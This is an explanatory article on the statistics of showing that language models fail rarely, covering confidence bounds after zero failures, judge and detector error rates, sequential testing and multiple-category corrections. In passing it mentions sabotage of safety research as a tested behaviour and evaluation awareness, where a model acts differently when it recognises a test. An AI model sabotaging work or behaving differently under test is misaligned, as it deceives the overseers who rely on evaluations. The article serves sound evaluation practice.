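# Statistical verification of low-risk behaviour in language models from small validation checks

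## What does a small safety check measure?

A small safety check of a language model measures how often the model does something harmful or unwanted on a few hundred or a few thousand test inputs. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in a text (the prompt) and writes a reply. Developers run small checks before they release a model, and outside evaluators run them on other organisations' models. The testers often find no failures. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research in four Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, and found none. How strongly such a result supports a claim of low risk depends on what the testers counted, where the inputs came from and how rare a failure must be before it stops mattering.

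A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of harm or misbehaviour, and the choice of definition can greatly change the measured failure rate. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave 90 prompts to several large language models (LLMs), 100 times each. When only plainly harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, failed 5.4% of the time. Counting answers that were not refusals as well raised its failure rate to 19.5%, but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B only from 1.3% to 1.7%. Each model's answers were the same under both definitions, yet Gemma's failure rate was about four times that of GPT-OSS under the narrow definition and about eleven times under the wider one.

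### One prompt, many answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can change the rest of the reply, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but some variation remains. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, attributes some of this variation to providers processing requests in batches, which affects the output.

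Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for refusals. Four small models each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, across four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed fixes the starting point of the random draws). Another program labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero it still changed for 5% to 12%, although some of those changes came from the labelling program rather than the model under test.

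So a single prompt has a per-prompt failure probability: the probability that this one fixed prompt yields a failure when the model samples its answer at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. For a prompt *x* one can write it as

*p*(*x*) = P(failure | prompt *x*).

The failure rate is something else. It is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in a failure. If a trial consists of one prompt and one answer, and *D*(*x*) is the share of prompt *x* in the distribution, the failure rate *r* is the average of the per-prompt probabilities:

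*r* = Σ *D*(*x*) · *p*(*x*), summed over all prompts *x*.

Very different models can have the same failure rate *r*. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 100 and never fails on the rest. Both have an *r* of 1%. A user who repeats any request 500 times will almost certainly get a failure from the first model, but with the second, 99 requests in 100 are safe however often the user repeats them. Testing 400 randomly drawn prompts once each estimates *r* but cannot distinguish the two models, whereas testing one prompt 400 times estimates *p*(*x*) for that prompt and leaves all the others untested.

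Testing each request once can miss many harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without trying to get round the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the steadiest of the five models, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

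The 74% is the share of prompts that produced at least one failure in 10,000 answers, not the share of answers that failed. A prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of failure per answer has a 63% chance of being counted, even though almost all its answers are safe. Labelling errors could also inflate the figure, since a program that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a similar result. If the program erred equally often on every model's answers, the Olmo result implies that errors could account for no more than about 18% of the prompts.

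*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test from its performance across the wider population of similar questions. "No failures on these 400 prompts" describes only the fixed set. A decision to release a model requires an estimate for the wider population, which is more uncertain because the testers might have drawn other prompts. NIST also separates variation between questions from variation among answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but in one set results varied less among answers to the same question and more between questions.

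### Trials, judges and detectors

A trial is the unit that testers count. NAAIMES uses the word for a single attempt at a test item, but depending on the study, the unit may be a prompt, a response, a whole conversation or an entire testing campaign. Rates for different units are not interchangeable, so a reported rate needs to state its unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate for users is seven times the rate for messages, although both describe the same traffic.

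Someone or something must then decide which outputs are failures. A judge is the person or program that labels outputs as failures or not during a study. Many studies now use a second language model for the job, which evaluators call LLM-as-a-judge. Two numbers describe how well a judge works:

- the detection rate, P(flagged | failure), is the share of true failures that the judge flags; other authors call it sensitivity or recall
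- the false-alarm rate, P(flagged | no failure), is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags

Neither people nor programs label replies perfectly. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In Larsen's study, one judge program gave inconsistent labels for 32% of the requests put to Llama 3.1 8B, while another gave them for 27%, based on the same answers. The NAAIMES guide therefore advises evaluators to check a program's labels against human ones on a representative sample. The guide deals mainly with tests of what models can do, but its advice applies at least as strongly to a search for rare failures, where a handful of wrong labels can outnumber the real cases. AISI similarly checked a program that looked for cheating during its tests, running it on examples people had found by hand to estimate how many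 it missed. AISI treats the program's counts as lower bounds.

A detector is a program that screens a model's outputs or internal states for failures while the model is in use. It may, for instance, block a reply or alert a human reviewer. The same two rates describe a detector and a judge, but a failure that a detector misses gets through to the user, while one that a judge misses makes a measurement wrong. Developers usually have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the detectors that screen for misuse in cyberattacks, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

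Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a detector that screens a million harmless conversations flags 10,000 of them. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Risk under a condition

An average over all use can hide a concentrated danger, so analysts also work with conditional risk, the probability of a failure given a stated condition. One common condition is the kind of input:

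P(failure | the input is of kind *K*).

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A model could fail on 2% of these messages and still have an overall failure rate of only one in 100,000 (0.0005 × 0.02), if it failed on nothing else. A random sample of 400 messages would rarely reveal the problem, because it would have only about an 18% chance of containing even one such message.

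For this reason OpenAI also runs tests on difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to draw out bad replies. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated judge scored an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour. The remaining 9% is also a conditional risk, but it is conditional on OpenAI having picked the conversation for its difficulty. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic, and multiplying 9% by 0.05% would not give the overall failure rate.

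The other common condition is that a detector has let the output through:

P(failure | the detector passed the output).

P(failure | the detector passed the output) is the risk in the outputs users receive. It is easy to confuse with P(the detector passed the output | failure), the share of failures that the detector misses, which equals one minus the detection rate. The risk in the passed outputs also depends on how common failures were before screening, so a detector that misses 5% of failures does not necessarily leave a 5% risk.

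### A clean test and a million conversations a day

Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant. Its reviewers label 400 test conversations and find no failures. Its engineers also run a failure detector on 40 planted failures, which are failures that people create or collect to test a detector. The detector catches 38 of them.

These are respectable results, but they leave three questions open. The first is how high the true failure rate could be when reviewers found no failures in 400 conversations. Statisticians answer this with an upper confidence bound, a limit calculated by a method whose limits are at or above the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated studies. The other two questions are whether the reviewers missed any failures and whether customers' conversations will resemble the 400.

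The detector caught 38 of the 40 planted failures, or 95%, but with so few cases the true detection rate may differ noticeably from 95%. Failures that arise on their own may not resemble the ones that engineers planted, and the two misses may share a feature that is common in real failures. None of the 40 cases was harmless, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. It is also far from clear how to combine the two results into one figure for the risk that remains once the detector is running.

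Precision matters here because of the volume of use. If the assistant handles one million conversations a day and fails in one conversation in 100,000, then

expected failures per day = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

At the same rate, a test of 400 conversations yields 0.004 failures on average, so the company would have to run the test 250 times to expect a single failure. A million a day is not an extreme volume. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that figure for 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, so a test can miss failures simply because it is much smaller than real use, even when its inputs come from exactly the same distribution.

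The figure of ten is an average. Broadwater, who uses the same multiplication, treats every answer as an independent event and calls this an approximation. The average does not depend on this assumption, but the variation from day to day does. If failures are independent, a day without any occurs about once in 22,000 days. If they cluster, perhaps because users share a prompt that works, the company might see weeks with few or no failures and then hundreds in a day, with the same average. Whether ten failures a day are tolerable depends on the harm they do, which could range from the nuisance of rude replies to a catastrophe caused by working instructions for a weapon.

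To argue from the clean test to a low failure rate in use, the company has to rely on a chain of assumptions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for such an inference: enough data, representative inputs, and results that generalise beyond the particular test items. Kaur also stresses that a measured harm rate belongs to the model, the testing procedure and the scoring rule together, which is a reason to treat the labels as a link of their own. The chain then has four links:

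- The testers ran enough trials for the failure rate that worries them. A sample that could reveal a rate of one in 50 may be useless for a rate of one in 100,000.
- The labels are correct. A judge that is blind to some kind of failure will report none of that kind in 400 conversations, and none in 400,000.
- The inputs are representative. The test distribution, from which the testers draw, has to match the deployment distribution, the mix that the model meets in real use, or the testers have to know how the two differ and correct for it.
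- The model behaves in the test as it does in use. NAAIMES warns that behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests a test. A model may have this ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, without ever mentioning it in its output.

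## What does a test with no failures show?

A test with no failures can rule out high failure rates but not low ones, and the number of trials decides where the line falls. Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability *p* and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* trials pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as the failure rate rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

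(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For the company that found no failures in 400 conversations, the bound is 0.746%, or about one in 134. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If many of the prompts were close variants of one another, they carry less information and the true bound is higher.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation therefore gives −*np* ≈ −3, or

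*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 trials. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with their medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, traces it to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 observations. It is still close with 20, giving 15% when the exact limit is 14%.

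At one million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 failures a day. The company's test results are consistent with any number of daily failures from none to just under 7,500. Eypasch and colleagues showed the same problem in surgery by applying the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One of the studies had recommended keyhole surgery as the method of choice, which Eypasch and colleagues thought was premature based on a single series.

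The bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual rate. No failures in 50 trials gives a bound of 5.8%, while four failures in 400 trials gives about 2.3%, but this doesn't show that the first model is more dangerous. Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when there are no failures, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. For the company's test, this would be 0.1%. This estimate is more useful for comparing two procedures, but it also depends only on the number of trials. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass the company's test 67% of the time, and one that fails once in a million would nearly always pass, so a test with no failures hardly distinguishes them.

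### What 95% confidence means

The company's calculation assumed a failure rate and worked out the probability of a clean test. It does not show a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.75%, because working out that probability also requires a view of which failure rates were plausible before the test. Misreading the result this way is a common mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read statistics, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

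The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated studies. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models on 400 prompts each, and every model has a true failure rate of exactly 1%. About 18 models would pass without a failure, and the laboratory would report a bound of 0.75% for each, which is too low. The other 982 or so would fail at least once and receive a correct bound of 1.18% or more, by a method described below. Over 95% of the 1,000 bounds would therefore be correct, even though every test with no failures would give a misleading result.

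### How often a bad model passes

Kaur calls what happened to those 18 models false certification. The false-certification probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that a model with failure rate *p* completes *n* trials without a failure. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this chance equals 5%. The table gives Kaur's figures for three test sizes, with an added column for the company's 400 trials.

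| True failure rate | 400 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67.0% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.1% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass a test of that size 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would still pass it 12% of the time. But a model that fails once in 100 trials would almost never pass either test, so a test with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate that high.

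The share of passing models that are unsafe differs from the false-certification probability because it also depends on how many of the tested models were unsafe to begin with. If none were, no clean result is a false certificate, regardless of the probability in the table.

Kaur recommends publishing the bound instead of only stating that no harmful outputs appeared. No failures in 520 trials gives a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. Zhu and Chang (2026) did this in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* when they tested a fault-finding method in simulation. The method raised no false alarms on 20 fault-free components. They reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, within the 20% tolerance they had set in advance, and stated that this did not show the method to be free of false alarms.

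### When some trials fail

The same reasoning extends to tests with failures. Suppose that *k* of *n* trials failed. The upper bound is now the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

P(*k* or fewer failures in *n* trials) = 0.05.

A computer solves this for *p* using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. For *k* = 0 the equation reduces to the one above. In a test of 400 conversations, a single failure weakens the company's claim without invalidating it, raising the bound from 0.75% to 1.18%. The bound is 1.57% with two failures and 1.93% with three.

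These are one-sided bounds, which limit the rate only from above. The exact two-sided interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, has a lower limit too, and it divides the permitted 5% error equally between the two ends. Its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would. After no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which for 400 trials is 0.92%. The one-sided 0.75% and the two-sided 0.92% are both correct 95% limits for the same result, so a report should state which kind it uses. The one-sided bound suits a decision about release, where only a high failure rate is a worry.

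The width of an interval depends heavily on the number of trials. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how well models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 breaches of a minimum safety standard in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. In the 90 cases involving Claude models, they found three breaches, a similar rate of 3.3%, but the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.4%. Claude's true breach rate could therefore have been several times lower than that of the group as a whole, or considerably higher.

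An exact interval also applies only to the unit counted as a trial, such as a prompt or an answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled many answers to one prompt, so their intervals apply only to that prompt's failure probability. Kaur discusses a harder case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But the testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per answer, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown. Even this much detail is unusual. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers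 for both failures and trials.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). If *q* is the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

*q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*).

With no failures, *q* is zero and so is everything after the ± sign. The interval then runs from 0% to 0% whether the test had ten trials or ten million, as if it had proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 400 trials, the interval runs from −0.24% to 0.74%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is about half the exact two-sided limit of 1.4%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when a clinical study records no adverse events.

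In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how misleading the normal interval is in small tests of language models. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval (1927), which still has some width when a test has no failures, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible. They prefer both to the exact interval, which is usually wider than it needs to be.

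That preference suits tests of ability better than searches for rare failures. In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one draw in 100 was below 1%. After no failures in 400 trials, the two-sided Wilson interval ends at 0.95%, slightly above the exact limit of 0.92%, so it is no more precise. The one-sided Wilson bound of 0.67% is lower than the exact 0.75%, but it is too optimistic. A model with a 0.67% failure rate would show no failures in 400 trials 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% the bound should allow. For a test with no failures, the exact bound is just as easy to calculate and keeps its guarantee.

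### A small study in six languages

The study in Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) is small enough to show both the uses and the limits of these intervals. Gaikwad examined whether safety tests written in English miss failures in other languages. He machine-translated harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, into five languages and gave them to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another program, Llama Guard, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The study took about two hours on a laptop. The reported results cover 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones, which include background text. The table gives the number of unsafe answers in each set, with two-sided 95% Wilson intervals for the rate.

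| Language | Standard: unsafe answers out of 50 | Interval for the rate | Contextual: unsafe answers out of 25 | Interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% to 7.1% | 0 | 0% to 13.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 3 | 4.2% to 30.0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 5 | 8.9% to 39.1% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% | 6 | 11.5% to 43.4% |
| Bengali | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% | 4 | 6.4% to 34.7% |
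| Swahili | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 6 | 11.5% to 43.4% |

Finding no failures in English does not show that the model is safe in English. Even with both sets combined, no failures in 75 prompts gives a one-sided upper bound of 3.9% on the failure rate. That is compatible with the 1.6% rate that Angell and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of English requests.

The study also cannot show how the other languages rank. Yoruba's contextual rate is twice Tagalog's, but the difference is only three answers, and their intervals overlap from 11.5% to 30%. On the standard requests, no single language clearly differs from English. Bengali has the most failures there, with four, while English has none. If the two languages had equal failure rates, all four failures would be in Bengali about 6% of the time.

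The evidence for a difference between English and the other languages combined is much stronger. There were 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in the other languages, and none to the 75 prompts in English. Gaikwad used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided if the true rates were equal, and got 0.13%. This figure overstates the evidence because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests translated into five languages. A request that gets a harmful answer in Hindi may well get one in Swahili too, so the results are not independent.

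The conclusion also holds under a stricter comparison of each language with English separately. Eight requests drew unsafe answers in Swahili, and none of them did in English. If language made no difference, each of the eight would have been as likely to fail in English as in Swahili, and the chance of all eight failing only in Swahili would be one in 256. For Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, the chance is one in 32. The evidence in *PresenceBench* is weaker. Its raters found six breaches in 72 cases when the model followed a policy for adapting to the user, and one in 72 when it did not. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, which includes zero, so *PresenceBench* does not claim that the policy reduces safety.

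Gaikwad found that Llama Guard flagged more answers in the five other languages. It is less certain that those answers were more harmful, since Llama Guard may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. Yoruba's contextual rate of 24% rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. Gaikwad acknowledges this, but also suggests reading the rates as lower bounds because machine translation removes slang and local references that real users would include. That doesn't follow while the labels remain unchecked, because false alarms would inflate the rates.

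### Kinds of failure that nobody saw

Gaikwad argues more broadly that a test can find only the harms its designers listed. A related problem affects listed harms that did not turn up. Suppose the company's reviewers counted 20 kinds of failure separately, such as insults, dangerous medical advice and leaked personal data. In the 400 conversations, they found a few insults and some dangerous medical advice, but no examples of several other kinds. Could they say that every kind they did not see has a rate below 0.75%?

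When a test of 400 conversations finds some of 20 kinds of failure but not others, the reviewers can't say with 95% confidence that every absent kind has a true rate below 0.75%. They could say this of any one kind they had named before the test, because a kind with a rate of 0.75% has a 5% chance of not appearing in 400 conversations. But if all 20 kinds had that rate and occurred independently, the chance that at least one would not appear would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. By looking only at the absent kinds, the reviewers select those that may be absent by luck. This problem doesn't arise in the company's actual test, which found no failures of any kind. There the 0.75% limits the total rate of all the failures that reviewers would recognise, and no single kind can exceed the total.

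*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) illustrates the problem with cancer records. New Zealand's health ministry counted 58 new cases among Māori women under 30 in 2006. Its study distinguished 75 types of cancer, and only 37 of them appeared in this group. The other 38 types are still possible in that population, and a doctor might want an upper limit on their rates that holds for all of them at once.

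The simplest remedy divides the permitted 5% error among all the kinds on the list. For *M* kinds, the rule of three then becomes

ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*.

With 400 trials, this gives about 1.5% for 20 kinds and 1.9% for 100. The increase is moderate because the bound grows only with the logarithm of *M*. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that counting only the kinds that stayed unseen would break the guarantee, since the data have determined which kinds those are.

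Testers often don't know how many kinds of failure exist. Painsky derived a bound that does not require this number, provided that each trial ends in either no failure or a failure of exactly one kind. For 400 trials the bound is about 1.75%, which is tighter than the simple remedy once the list has more than about 50 kinds. Real conversations can break the condition, because a single reply may contain both an insult and a leaked address. For that case, Colombi and colleagues proved that if the number of kinds is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the number of trials alone. Their alternative also uses the counts of the kinds that did appear.

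All these bounds limit the frequency of the most common unseen kind of failure, but the unseen kinds together can be far more frequent. If there were 100 independent kinds of failure, each occurring in one conversation in 1,000, about 67 of them would not appear in a sample of 400 conversations. Each of these would be well below the 1.9% limit, yet about 6.5% of later conversations would contain at least one of them.

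## How should a small check be designed?

Testers should first decide the highest failure rate they can tolerate, then work out how many trials would rule out anything higher. Suppose a company's chat assistant is sometimes rude, and the company will accept any rate below 1%. If 299 trials produce no rude replies, the company can use the zero-failure formula to rule out a rate of 1% or higher at 95% confidence. Lower rates take more trials to rule out. Kaur gives 2,995 trials for a rate of one in 1,000 and 299,572 for one in 100,000.

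The company could also allow a few failures in a longer test. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes how factory inspectors do this when they sample a batch of goods. They fix a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most defects a passing sample may contain. To rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, the company needs 473 trials with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two. The table shows how often models with different true failure rates would pass.

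| Rule for passing | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 trials, at most 1 failure | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 trials, at most 2 failures | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 773 trials, at most 3 failures | 5% | 46% | 93% | 99% |

All four rules give the same protection against a model with a 1% failure rate, but the shortest test often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the company's limit, passes the 299-trial test only 55% of the time. To pass that test 95% of the time, a model would need a failure rate of about one in 5,800. The longer tests take more work but reject good models less often. They also reduce the temptation to rerun a failed test, and rerunning it would undo the guarantee.

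Many evaluators seem to skip this calculation. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applied it to published evaluations that had reported no sign of a dangerous ability, and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### Stopping early

In a fixed-size test, the testers choose the number of trials beforehand and give a verdict at the end. They may safely stop early once the verdict can no longer change. Under the 299-trial rule, a single failure determines the verdict, so testing a model that fails 5% of the time would typically take only about 20 trials.

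Stopping a test because the results look good makes it more likely to pass a model that fails too often. Suppose a company plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, but sees one. It extends the test to 473 trials, with one failure allowed, and if it sees a second, it extends the test again to 628, with two allowed. Each rule alone would pass a model with a 1% failure rate 5% of the time. Together they pass it 9.3% of the time, because the model gets three chances. With no limit on extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually. The same problem arises if testers recalculate the ordinary upper bound on the failure rate as they go and stop once it is low enough.

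A sequential test allows for repeated looks at the data from the start. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which Wald (1945) published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. For the company it could work like this:

1. Choose a bad rate and a good rate, here 1% and 0.2%. Choose the acceptable risk of passing a bad model, here 5%, and of rejecting a good one, here 10%.
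2. After each trial, update the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at the bad rate than at the good one. The ratio starts at 1. A trial without a failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992. A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.002, or 5.
3. Pass the model if the ratio falls to 0.05/(1 − 0.10), which is 1/18. Reject it if the ratio rises to (1 − 0.05)/0.10, which is 9.5. Otherwise run another trial.

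If no failures occur, the model passes after 360 trials. Each failure adds about 200 trials, because it takes that many trials without a failure to cancel the fivefold increase that a failure causes. The model is rejected if two failures occur in about the first 120 trials, or three in the first 320.

This test takes about 530 trials on average for a model with a 0.2% failure rate, about 30% fewer than the 773 needed by the closest fixed-size rule in the table. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the dangerous ability is absent. The saving depends on how far the true rate is from the decision boundary. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, reports a 78% saving for tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

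No other test with the same two error risks needs fewer trials on average at the two chosen rates, but individual runs can still be long. About one in nine models with a 0.2% failure rate would need more than 760 trials, so the company should set a maximum and decide what happens if the test reaches it. Bhardwaj's framework has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. In one of his examples, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its trials. That result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. The example assumes that the tester chose the number of trials beforehand. Trying 50, then 100, then 200 until the agent passed would repeat the company's mistake.

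Wald's limits are approximate, so the actual risk of passing a 1% model in the company's test is about 5.2%. Lowering the passing limit from 1/18 to 1/20 reduces that risk to 5% or less, but increases the length of a clean test from 360 trials to 373.

A betting argument justifies the stricter limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against a failure rate of 1%. The money grows by 0.8% after every clean trial and shrinks to a fifth after every failure. On average, the bettor gains nothing if the true rate is 1% and loses money if it is higher. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. The 299-trial test is the most aggressive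 version of this bet, in which a clean record reaches $20 after 299 trials but a single failure loses everything.

Researchers have begun to build evaluations on this guarantee. *CELEUS* (2026) uses it to let testers stop at any round while keeping the chance of a false conclusion below a chosen level. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends it to testers who choose their next inputs based on earlier results, which ordinary tests do not allow.

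Some stopping rules are designed to reach a set precision instead of a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that stops sampling once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine trial settings, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the average score by less than one percentage point. But the lowest success rate in those settings was about 5%, well above the rates that matter for rare failures. For rates below 1%, the tool by default requires an interval five times narrower. With the target width of five percentage points used in the trials, the interval would be one point wide, which is still too wide to establish a rate of one in 1,000.

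### Several kinds of harm

If a company tests a model separately for 20 kinds of harm and releases it only if it passes every test, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests to guard against releasing a bad model. A model that leaks personal data 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for such leaks, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20.

Even good models will rarely pass a separate test for every kind of harm. If a model had a true rate of 0.2% for each kind, its chance of passing 20 independent 299-trial tests would be about one in 160,000. Even if each test had 773 trials and allowed up to three failures, the model would pass all 20 only 23% of the time. A company with many categories therefore needs larger samples or higher acceptance numbers than the table suggests.

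If the company wants to publish a list of the categories that passed, it needs a correction, because some may have passed by luck. The simplest method, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted 5% error among all the categories. With 20 categories, each may contribute only 0.25%, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 597.

Bhardwaj uses Holm-Bonferroni, a less demanding version of the Bonferroni correction. Both methods use each category's p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true failure rate were 1%. Suppose the company has found no failures in 500 trials for insults, 400 for medical advice and 300 for data leaks. The p-values are 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.9%. Bonferroni would require each to be below 1.67%, a third of 5%, so only the claim about insults would pass. Holm-Bonferroni compares the smallest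 p-value with 1.67%, the next with 2.5% and the largest with 5%, and stops at the first one above its limit. All three claims pass, and the chance of making any false claim is still at most 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive an even more lenient correction from a test by the statistician R. J. Simes. However, the basic Simes test can show only that at least one category is below its limit, and its guarantee does not hold for every kind of dependence between categories.

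### Comparing two models

It takes far more data to show that one model is safer than another than to put a limit on one model's failure rate. Statisticians describe the ability of a test to find a real difference by its power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%. If the two failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed for each model at a one-sided 5% error level is approximately

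*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The two constants come from the bell curve, the first for the 5% error level and the second for 80% power. Detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, as Kaur also found. At that size, the model with the 1% failure rate should produce about 37 failures and the other about 18. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the new model is worse, needs 4,670 prompts per model.

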